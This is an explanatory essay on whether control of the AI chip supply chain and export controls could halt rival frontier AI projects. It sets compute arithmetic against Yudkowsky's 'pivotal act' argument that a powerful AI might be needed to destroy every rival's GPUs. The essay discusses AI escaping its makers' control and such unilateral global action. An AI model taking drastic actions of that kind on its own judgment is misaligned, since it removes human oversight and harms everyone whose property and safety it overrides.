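# Whether control of the chip supply could halt rival frontier AI projects without a powerful AI

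## What a frontier training run needs and who controls the supply

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them by running very large calculations on specialised chips. Some writers on AI risk expect that a future system could escape its makers' control and cause a catastrophe, possibly a final one. On that view, one careful developer does not make the world safe, because a careless one can still build the dangerous system a year later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest of these writers, has argued that somebody would therefore need a powerful AI to stop every rival project, and he calls a step of that kind a pivotal act. In theory, states have another tool, because the chips come from very few firms and governments can order those firms not to supply a customer. The question is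 whether states can use such policies to stop others from building a dangerous AI.

### Measuring a training run

A current AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds in text, images or computer code, compares the network's predictions with the real data, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model for users is called inference. One answer takes very little computing compared with the training run, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the world's AI chips were already being used for inference, because there are so many users.

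Compute is computing power, whether used for training or inference. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP counts a total amount of work, so a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP, or about 10^26.

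*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes two legal thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10^26 figure is still convenient for worked examples, but nobody has shown by measurement that danger starts there.

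Developers spend on this scale because more compute has produced better models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the increase came from buying more chips. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which show that a model's average error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. These laws are a poor guide to particular skills, which can appear rather suddenly, so nobody can use them to tell how much compute would make a model dangerous.

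Now for the example. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that came out in 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second. A training run gets only about 40% of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 25,000 of them:

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

A project with fewer chips can do the same run by training for longer. With a tenth as many chips, the run takes a little over three years, and with four times as many it takes a month.

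Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the most detailed public counts, bases the conversion on each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers. This leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how well a chip trains a model. American export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a seller cannot get a chip under the limit by quoting its speed at a different precision.

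A cluster of 25,000 H100s is small by current standards. Epoch AI's best guess is that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. The example needs one in 800 of those sold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. If 4 million could all be used for one training run, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 17 hours.

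### The supply chain, stage by stage

An AI chip passes through several kinds of company before anyone trains a model on it. A stage in this process is a chokepoint if so few firms can perform it that a government can block it. Only some of the stages below are chokepoints.

The first step in the supply chain is chip design, which Nvidia, of California, leads. Its chips supply a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, account for most of the rest. The other two of the largest designers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are AMD, also American, and Huawei, of China. A newcomer needs years to compete, partly because engineers have been writing AI software for Nvidia's chips since the early 2010s, and a company selling a new chip must either make it run that software or persuade them to rewrite it. Even so, control of design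 gives weak leverage over rivals, because a design is a file, and Google and Amazon have shown that a rich company can produce a good one if another company will manufacture the chip.

Lithography prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The Dutch firm ASML sells most of them, and Nikon and Canon of Japan also make them. The most advanced chips rely on extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength draws finer lines. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that ASML was the only maker of EUV machines. EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin some 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and the German firm Zeiss polishes the mirrors that guide it. A newcomer therefore has to reproduce the skills of ASML's suppliers as well as those of ASML.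 Some analysts think chipmakers can do without EUV if they accept a large loss of efficiency, and Chinese firms are trying to do so.

Fabrication, the manufacture of the chips, takes hundreds of steps of printing, etching and coating. TSMC, of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) puts TSMC at 70.4% two quarters earlier. These figures cover every kind of contract chip, including cheap ones for televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced chips, which was about 90% in 2020. Using a wider definition that includes companies that manufacture their own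 designs, Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026.

Money is one reason a newcomer cannot catch up quickly. In 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a veteran industry commentator puts TSMC's capital spending at $62 billion for 2026 and expects at least $93 billion in 2027. The other reason is yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work. Engineers raise it through years of small adjustments, and money speeds this up only to a limited extent. Although Samsung has made chips for decades, improving the yield of its newest process is still one of its main goals, according to the same report.

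The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. Without HBM, the processor idles while it waits for data. Nearly all HBM comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives them 50%, 33% and 18% of the market respectively for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the ranking within the group can change, but the table lists no fourth firm. HBM is difficult to make even for experienced firms. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that Samsung was first to complete validation of the newest generation, HBM4, while SK Hynix, the market leader, had to postpone mass production until the third quarter because of a fault in synchronising the interface.

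Packaging joins processor and memory on a single base. TSMC leads here too, with a process called CoWoS. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its monthly capacity to 125,000 wafers, though this figure doesn't directly measure market share. Some overflow orders go to other packaging firms, including ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. The connections between the parts are microscopic, and a mistake ruins both a finished processor and expensive memory, so customers test a new supplier for a long time before they trust it.

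Server assembly is the stage of the supply chain where a government has the least power to block supply. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States build most of the well-known AI machines, but many other companies can assemble chips, power supplies and cooling into a rack. A newcomer would need a few years to master liquid cooling and win large customers at the top of the market, but it could build some working servers with little more than the chips.

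The last part of the supply is the data centres and the cloud companies that own them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Most of them rent part of it out. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use capacity rented from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller firm CoreWeave. Some of the most advanced AI developers could therefore lose access to the computers they use if a cloud company stopped renting to them. A new cloud company needs a site, permits, a grid connection and several billion dollars, and then has to wait for chips.

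The stages also differ in how fast a block would work. If ASML stopped selling machines to a country, the machines already there would keep making chips and the effect on data centres would take years to show, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. Blocking manufacturing also would not affect the 20 million H100-equivalents that buyers already have.

### Why compute is easier to govern than the rest of AI

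The best-known case for governing AI through its hardware is still the February 2024 paper by Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, though it is now partly a historical document. They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found four properties that make compute the easiest to control.

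Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy supply of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At that rate, the 25,000 chips in the example would draw about 32 megawatts, and satellites can find industrial sites of that size. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a state can put a data centre underground or inside another factory, and that developers may learn to spread one run over many smaller sites. Seeing the building also does not reveal the work inside. Checking whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one (workload verification) is a separate and harder problem than checking where the chip is (location verification). A modest run is also harder to pick out now that there are so many AI chips. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,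 Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) puts the power needs of all AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, of which the example would take about 0.3%.

Computing power is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one project is using a chip, another cannot. Algorithms and data are different, because anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it for free, even after the original is gone. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

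Inspectors can count chips and look up each model's speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good way to count talent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that most chip companies do not disclose exact sales, so outsiders have to estimate them. A government with the power to demand order books would get more accurate figures, but only for companies it can compel to hand them over.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, which results from the high barriers to entry and the difficulty of raising output quickly described above. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, compares this concentration with nuclear controls in its summary of the paper. Each dual-use product on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some stages of the compute supply chain have between one and three.

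Several of the facts behind this argument have since changed. In early 2024 no publicly known model had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, an amount that now looks small compared with the computing capacity of the leading developers. Sastry and colleagues credited Nvidia with over 90% of data-centre graphics processors. Today's 60% figure covers all AI chips, so the two are not directly comparable, but Google's own chips are now too important to leave out, and Epoch AI ranks Google as the largest owner of AI compute because of them. TSMC also has new competition in the most advanced chipmaking. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought out devices made on 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, although these were a laptop processor and a phone processor rather than data-centre AI chips.

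Blocking the supply of AI chips would disrupt the chip industry more now than it would have in 2022. The paper estimated that AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips that year, so a government could restrict them and leave the rest of the industry largely alone. TrendForce now reports that demand for AI processors has filled TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines. A state that stopped the flow of AI chips today would stop a large part of the business of the world's most important chipmaker.

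Bernabei and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the main constraint on this kind of regulation was political rather than technological. That may well be right for regulation. A regulator who can see nine-tenths of the industry's compute is doing a good job, and the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues proposed, such as a chip registry and reports from cloud companies, would be useful even with gaps. Stopping every rival is a much stricter aim, because a single large enough gap would defeat it.

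### The condition for a halt

Two quantities decide the matter. A project's reachable compute is the most it can gather by buying, making, smuggling or renting chips. The required compute is what it takes, with the methods of the day, to train a system of a given dangerous capability. A halt holds as long as the largest reachable compute of any project stays below the required compute:

max(reachable compute of each project) < required compute

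Chip controls limit the computing power available to an AI project. States can apply them in two ways. Under withholding, one state or bloc denies its rivals chips, chipmaking tools or cloud access while it continues to build AI itself. Under a joint halt, rival states agree to stop or cap large training runs, including their own. Better training methods reduce the computing power a project needs, and export controls cannot stop those methods from spreading.

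How strict chip controls must be depends on the required compute. Suppose a project is willing to train for a year, again at 40% of the chips' top speed. If the required compute is 10^26 FLOP, states must keep every project in the world below about 7,900 H100s, which is one in 2,500 of the chips sold by the end of 2025. If it is 10^28, the ceiling is about 790,000, or one in 25. Controls that leak a little would be enough at 10^28 FLOP but would fail at 10^26. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the required compute differs from one danger to another. The American executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that train mainly on biological sequences. Chip controls cannot stop a run of that size, because 25 H100s, which fit in three or four servers, can complete it in the same 116 days.

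The condition also assumes that a rival has to train its own system. Sastry and colleagues point out that a thief can copy a finished model's weights, and that running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips. Under withholding, one side keeps building, so a dangerous system might leak from its own data centres. A joint halt avoids this problem if it starts before there is such a system to steal.

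The difference between halting a rival and only delaying it is important. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the strongest rival can get a hundredth of the compute it needs. If the compute it can get doubles every year while better methods halve the requirement, the gap shrinks by a factor of four a year and closes in about three years and four months. To turn this delay into a halt, states would have to tighten the controls as fast as the requirement falls, or slow down the research that lowers it. Even keeping a rival's compute from growing is hard, because the world's stock of AI compute has lately doubled about every seven months, and a smuggler who always gets the same small fraction of it has twice as many chips each time. A delay may still be well worth having if somebody uses the time, for instance to make AI systems safer or to negotiate, but the original worry remains because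 the careless developer still gets the required compute a few years later.

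## The view that chip policy cannot stop every rival

A careless developer who gets the required compute a few years late is also a central worry of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, will kill everyone. Most of the list is about alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its makers intend, but four points near the beginning together argue that only a powerful AI can stop rival projects.

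### From many rivals to a powerful AI

Yudkowsky first argues that the technology spreads fast. GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker projects with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. For the halt condition, this means the required compute falls until almost anybody can reach it. He doesn't derive the two years or the five projects, but the argument would work about as well with five years and two projects.

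He also considers what would happen if all the powerful projects agreed to hold back. He thinks this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. So he doesn't think a halt by policy is impossible in principle, but chip controls would meet only the hardware condition.

Yudkowsky argues that a cautious developer cannot prevent catastrophe by building only weak, harmless AI. He compares such an AI to a sponge, which is also harmless but would not stop Facebook AI Research, his usual example of a careless developer, from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that somebody has to perform the pivotal act while only one or a few projects have AGI.

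His argument depends mainly on the premise that no weak AI can perform such an act. He says people cannot stop every rival today because the rivals do not want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who might try to make them. An AI that could stop them would have to work out things its makers could not, so they could not rely on its being weak to keep it safe. He also thinks they could not safely check its plan beforehand, because an AI whose actions people can fully foresee is weaker than they are. He concludes that the world needs a powerful AI, aligned well enough to carry out one very large task, and that the alignment has to work the first time. He did not think the field was on course to build such an AI.

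His example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", which he imagined tiny machines doing all over the world. He did not recommend it, because machines that search the open environment for chips would be needlessly difficult to align. He chose it because he expected every real pivotal act to be politically unmentionable, and he could honestly say he was not proposing this one. He meant it to show roughly how much power stopping everyone would take, and called it a mild overestimate. The example also serves as a test for alignment proposals. In his view, a method that could not align a system strong enough to shut down all the world's GPUs does not solve the problem, even if it works well on a chatbot.

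The weak point is the inference that people cannot stop the rivals because nobody has done so. Governments have a lot of power that they have not used for this purpose, as readers of the essay noticed almost immediately.

### Bombing the fabs without any AI

One commenter asked whether the American government could bomb every advanced chip factory (fab) without having AGI. This would prevent AGI if existing chips were not good enough for it, and would slow its development considerably even if they were.

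Another commenter replied that this was "sort of" right, and that he had become fairly optimistic about pivotal acts that need no AI. His doubts were about access and legitimacy. Something would have to change before the American government would do it, and the government would then have to remain legitimate enough to keep bombing new fabs. The other great powers might agree, or the first raid might start a world war. The work might also move underground instead of stopping. He then asked whether the world would be better off. He thought humanity could manage with the hardware of the 2010s, but he knew of no plan for using the years of poor hardware to make progress on alignment.

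The first commenter answered that burning all GPUs does no better on any of these points, which seems right. He thought secret fabs were unrealistic because advanced fabs are so expensive, and he preferred negotiation to bombs. He wrote that a small number of decision-makers in the United States and China could agree to slow hardware progress if they were convinced of the danger, though neither they nor he was convinced.

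This exchange moves the difficulty from engineering to politics, but a technical problem remains because bombing the fabs would not destroy the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already sold. Together, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, and a project with 1% of them could perform 2.5 × 10^27. Bombing the fabs would therefore halt dangerous training only if it required more compute than that, or if somebody also took control of the existing chips.

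Political will may be no easier to find than a technical solution. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that even a consensus about AI risk might well produce a totally unproductive response. But he doubted that a pivotal act by an aligned AI was the only way to prevent unaligned AIs.

### Who should do the stopping

Andrew Critch, another researcher concerned with extinction from AI, criticized the plan on different grounds in 2022. He had heard dozens of people argue that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy every other group's hardware, because otherwise one of them would build an unsafe AGI. Critch agreed that unsafe projects were dangerous and must not be allowed to continue, but he wanted "the world" to stop them, rather than the group that built the AGI. Long before it has AGI, he argued, that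 group will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

Critch thought that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. A company that plans to attack its competitors will find it hard to hire people, and the people it does hire will distrust outsiders and eventually one another. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the company gets its powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use it quickly before somebody stops it. Critch accepted some uses of force and thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he thought AI companies should not be the ones planning to do it.

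Yudkowsky replied that this sounded obviously impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous) banned first, which he said should be vastly simpler. The challenge is fair, because Critch described how persuasion might work but did not show that it would work in time or in every country that matters. But one failure to ban something else does not show that governments would fail here, particularly after a frightening demonstration.

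Researchers at DeepMind also doubted the need for a pivotal act. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team responded to each of Yudkowsky's points, and this was among those they disagreed with most. They accepted that the period of acute risk has to end somehow, but not that a few people must end it with one sudden action. One wrote that humans could do it without an AGI. They were divided on whether the world can cooperate to avoid AGI, and even the hopeful answers were modest. One member thought cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might end the danger or at least buy time. Eight anonymous opinions prove little, and these people worked for a company that was building the technology. But their disagreement shows that someone can accept most of Yudkowsky's fears about AI and still reject his conclusion about how to stop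 rivals.

A later forum post drew the opposite conclusion from his premises. Its author agreed that one aligned AI protects nobody if others can still build unaligned ones. He argued that, since the leading companies did not appear to be planning a pivotal act, only regulation of hardware or data could protect the world, whether or not alignment was solved. Regulation strong enough to keep advanced AI from everyone except a few approved laboratories could also keep it from those laboratories. If states could maintain such a ban, they would have dealt with the risk of extinction without solving alignment, so he wanted people who care about that risk to work on regulation first.

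The argument moves rather quickly from "almost everyone" to "everyone". The approved laboratories have the most chips and the most influence over their governments, so they may be the hardest to include. A reader also objected that an aligned AGI could help detect dangerous projects. The author accepted this but pointed out that only a state could lawfully force people not to build AI, so the AGI would assist regulation, not replace it. He ranked regulation above a pivotal act as a personal bet, without an estimate to support it.

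### Controls that push developers to adapt

Some people with no interest in pivotal acts also think chip controls will fail. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an article from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI and keep the US ahead. It attributes this partly to smuggling, but more fundamentally to developers having found ways to improve AI without more computing power. They can make algorithms more efficient, design models better, or get more out of a finished model when it runs.

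The main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data, and calls it a rational market response to the controls. Chatham House also acknowledges that the controls seem to limit the computing power of Chinese companies. In terms of the condition for a halt, the controls lowered DeepSeek's reachable compute, while its engineers lowered the required compute.

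DeepSeek's success is a worse sign for a halt than for the policy that the article criticises. A policy meant to preserve a lead still achieves something if it delays a rival's cheaper copy by a year, but a halt fails as soon as the rival catches up. However, DeepSeek was helped by other companies that kept building better models and showing what was possible. A joint halt would remove some of that help, so the example does not show how fast a developer could adapt with nobody ahead of it. It is also hard to know how much of the adaptation the controls caused, because even companies that can buy all the chips they want have a financial reason to make training cheaper.

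The article also argues that countries increasingly compete to spread AI through their economies, often with smaller models. This competition may matter a great deal for trade, but it has little bearing on a halt, because a state that wants to prevent dangerous training can let a rival sell as many small models as it likes.

The article's most sweeping claim is that "any single point of control will be circumvented". A few cases of adaptation and smuggling cannot establish such a general rule. The article still supports controlling compute, but through several layers: thresholds for training compute, limits on who may run which queries on advanced models, and checks on who uses such models through the cloud. Getting round all of these at once would be harder than getting round one, but that is enough only for a government that wants to slow its rivals rather than stop them. The article adds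 that the layers would last only as long as Washington or Beijing chose to maintain them.

### Does a halt have to be complete and permanent?

Both versions of this view rely on completeness, the requirement that a halt stop every rival project. This requirement is hard to meet. If there were 20 rivals and controls had a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 20 would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

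This sum leaves out two advantages of chip policy. Most rivals depend on the same few suppliers, so their chances of being stopped are not independent, and a block at TSMC or ASML would succeed or fail against many of them at once. A halt also does not require finding every chip, whereas burning all GPUs would. If the required compute is 10^28 FLOP, a group with 10,000 hidden H100s has far fewer than the 790,000 it would need for a year-long run. If the requirement is only 10^26 FLOP, the group has enough.

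The claim that a halt must stop every project also assumes that a single missed project would be fatal. Some people think that aligned AI systems could defend the world against an unaligned one, in which case a halt could miss a few projects and still work. According to the forum post, attack would probably beat defence, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on this being true.

Making the halt permanent is harder. If the required compute is 10^28 FLOP at the start of a ten-year halt, and better methods halve it every year (the invented rate used earlier), it falls about a thousandfold by the end. The ceiling for each project would then have to drop from 790,000 H100s to about 770. Tightening the controls that far would mean taking chips away from people who already own them.

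Whether ten years would be enough depends on what people could do with them. In an earlier online discussion, one participant said that destroying every fab would not count as pivotal, because the fabs would be back a generation later. Another answered that if catastrophe were between six months and two years away, ten extra years would multiply the time for solving alignment by between 5 and 20. This is a good reply if the extra years are as useful as ordinary ones, but they may not be. Some researchers expect alignment to become easier when they have more capable systems to study, and they would not have those systems during a halt. Yudkowsky thinks that having only one chance would make the problem terrifyingly hard even with unlimited time. Still, his early list of pivotal events included preventing hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", so a long temporary halt by states would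 seem to count too.

The same two demands would be hard for a powerful AI to meet. People would still know how to make GPUs after every existing one was burned, so Yudkowsky specified that the machines would also have to prevent anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU. They would have to do this indefinitely, and chip designers might learn what the machines look for and disguise their products. An engineer who replied to Critch compared the plan with Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck Iran's uranium centrifuges. Two states probably built it, and they knew the details of the one type of target it had, yet he estimated that it destroyed perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. He added that an AGI would need factories and custom machinery before it could do anything on this scale, and that competitors and governments would notice while its owners waited for the parts.

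Defenders of the plan can argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would overcome these obstacles and could keep responding as rivals adapted. They may be right, but they are assuming that the AI has whatever ability the plan requires. Political obstacles would also remain. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not see any current owner of a large AI laboratory, or its government, knowingly going along with a pivotal act.

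Yudkowsky also held the AI to a standard far below certainty. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI for this task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Critch objected that such statements encourage desperate moves, which he considered a large part of the remaining danger. Anyone who would accept those odds cannot reject chip controls merely because they might miss a project or expire. Yudkowsky would have to show that the AI is more likely to succeed than the controls, after counting the chance that it is not aligned. His institute, MIRI, has since drafted a treaty that would limit both hardware and research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the treaty would give the world "breathing room".

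## The view that a leading bloc can withhold chips from rivals

Much of the appeal of export controls is that, unlike MIRI's treaty, they do not need China's signature. The United States and a few allies control most of the chokepoints in the chip supply and can refuse to sell. Most people who favour withholding chips want to stay ahead of China, and few of them discuss halting rival projects. Their proposals are still relevant to a halt because they limit the compute a rival can get.

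### The case for withholding

The AI developer Anthropic makes one of the fullest recent cases for this view in *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for that year. Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by then. In one scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it has left the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

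Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei's total output in 2026 will have 4% of the processing performance of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. It also cites a study finding that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close to the leading ones by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It says they collect those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

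Anthropic says that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need compute. This is also a reply to people who think that chip controls merely make Chinese engineers more efficient. As AI systems do more of the research, the side with more chips should find improvements faster. That seems plausible, but the advantage lasts only while the improvements stay secret.

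Anthropic thinks a large lead would also make AI safer, because companies in a close race have less time to test their models and governments hesitate to regulate them. It expects that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if China were well behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. It also does not show how it arrived at its figure of 12 to 24 months.

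The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is less confident about the near term. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. About 1.9 million of China's chips would be Huawei's, and the rest would be Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market. The projection left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

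CSIS argues that Beijing could pool its chips and give one laboratory enough to compete, so these national totals are not what matters. The halt condition also depends on the best-supplied project. CSIS judged that China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. It expects the controls to become effective later, when a single frontier model takes millions of chips and a mixture of smuggled, weakened and domestically made ones is no longer enough. It says the goal is to raise the barriers to entry, not to impose a perfect embargo.

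Withholding chips would keep a rival from matching the largest training runs of 2030, but not necessarily from training something dangerous. A cluster of 500,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous system requires only 10^27, a rival with that cluster could train it even if somebody else had ten times as many chips.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, wants to use the chokepoints to make other countries regulate AI. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its members to export nuclear material to states that do not accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had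 certified. To qualify, a state would need rules for its own developers, such as risk assessments before large training runs and audits of data centres. A state that failed could change its rules and apply again, whereas the controls in force when Belfield wrote offered China no such route.

Belfield would build the agreement in stages. Chipmakers and cloud companies would first report every transfer to a registry, which could start with only six companies. Members would then make the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for it, require security features on the chips, and finally refuse chips to states outside the agreement. Belfield thinks only five producers would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

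He also argues that an excluded state could not rely on a stockpile, because new chips soon outclass old ones. This is a good argument that the state would fall behind its competitors, but a weaker one that it could not build a dangerous system. Five-year-old chips still do as many operations a second as they did when new. If better methods keep lowering the compute required for such a system, a stockpile that was once too small can become large enough without any new chips.

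Belfield acknowledges several other problems. His agreement would give states a reason to smuggle chips or make their own and would divide the world into those allowed to have the technology and those not. It could also antagonise China further. He accepts that the plan would be much less useful if developers found much more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training over many sites.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

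TSMC makes its best chips in Taiwan, but American export law can still apply to them. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to some goods made abroad with American technology.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. Both companies are foreign, and the chip never enters the United States. But TSMC's production line includes machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, and engineers usually lay out advanced chips with American software. The rule therefore treats the chip as a direct product of American technology. One essential American machine is enough for this, however little of the chip's value is American. If the chip exceeds the performance limits and is going to a restricted country or company, TSMC needs a licence from the US Commerce Department.

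Washington used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped filling Huawei's orders. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk fines and could lose its supply of American machines and spare parts. The rule is powerful as long as those are hard to replace. It wouldn't cover a factory that used no American tools or software. It also doesn't cover transactions in which no goods change hands, so Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in Malaysia.

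### The American controls from 2022 to 2026

The present controls began in October 2022, under President Biden. The Commerce Department required a licence to sell China any chip that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had nearly the computing power of an H100 but slower connections to other chips, and sold it legally in China for several months in 2023. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on H800s.

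In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. It also began to limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by selling many small, fast chips instead of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below one of the new limits and only 15% of an H100's. But the H20 has very fast memory, which makes it much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP. If all 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in the CSIS projection reached China, they would equal about 285,000 H100s by TPP.

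In December 2024 the department restricted exports of HBM and more kinds of chipmaking machine. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with controlled American goods needs a licence.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, was much more ambitious. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy chips freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have been able to buy none. Most other countries would have had a national limit equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years, with larger amounts for companies that met security conditions. The rule would have been the closest yet to a worldwide system for withholding chips. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, two days before companies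 had to comply.

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the policy on China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20, and a few months later it allowed them again. In December 2025 it went further, announcing that it would permit sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Huawei to take the market. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the strongest argument against the controls is a similar one, that they give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve.

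Under a January 2026 rule, the department would consider H200 sales to China case by case, limit shipments to half of the chip's American sales, and require sellers to certify that their customers kept the chips from the Chinese military. The American government would collect a 25% tariff. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the draft conditions and passed their comments to the government, though it is unclear whether officials adopted any. Khawam writes that the limit would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what its own factories were likely to produce that year.

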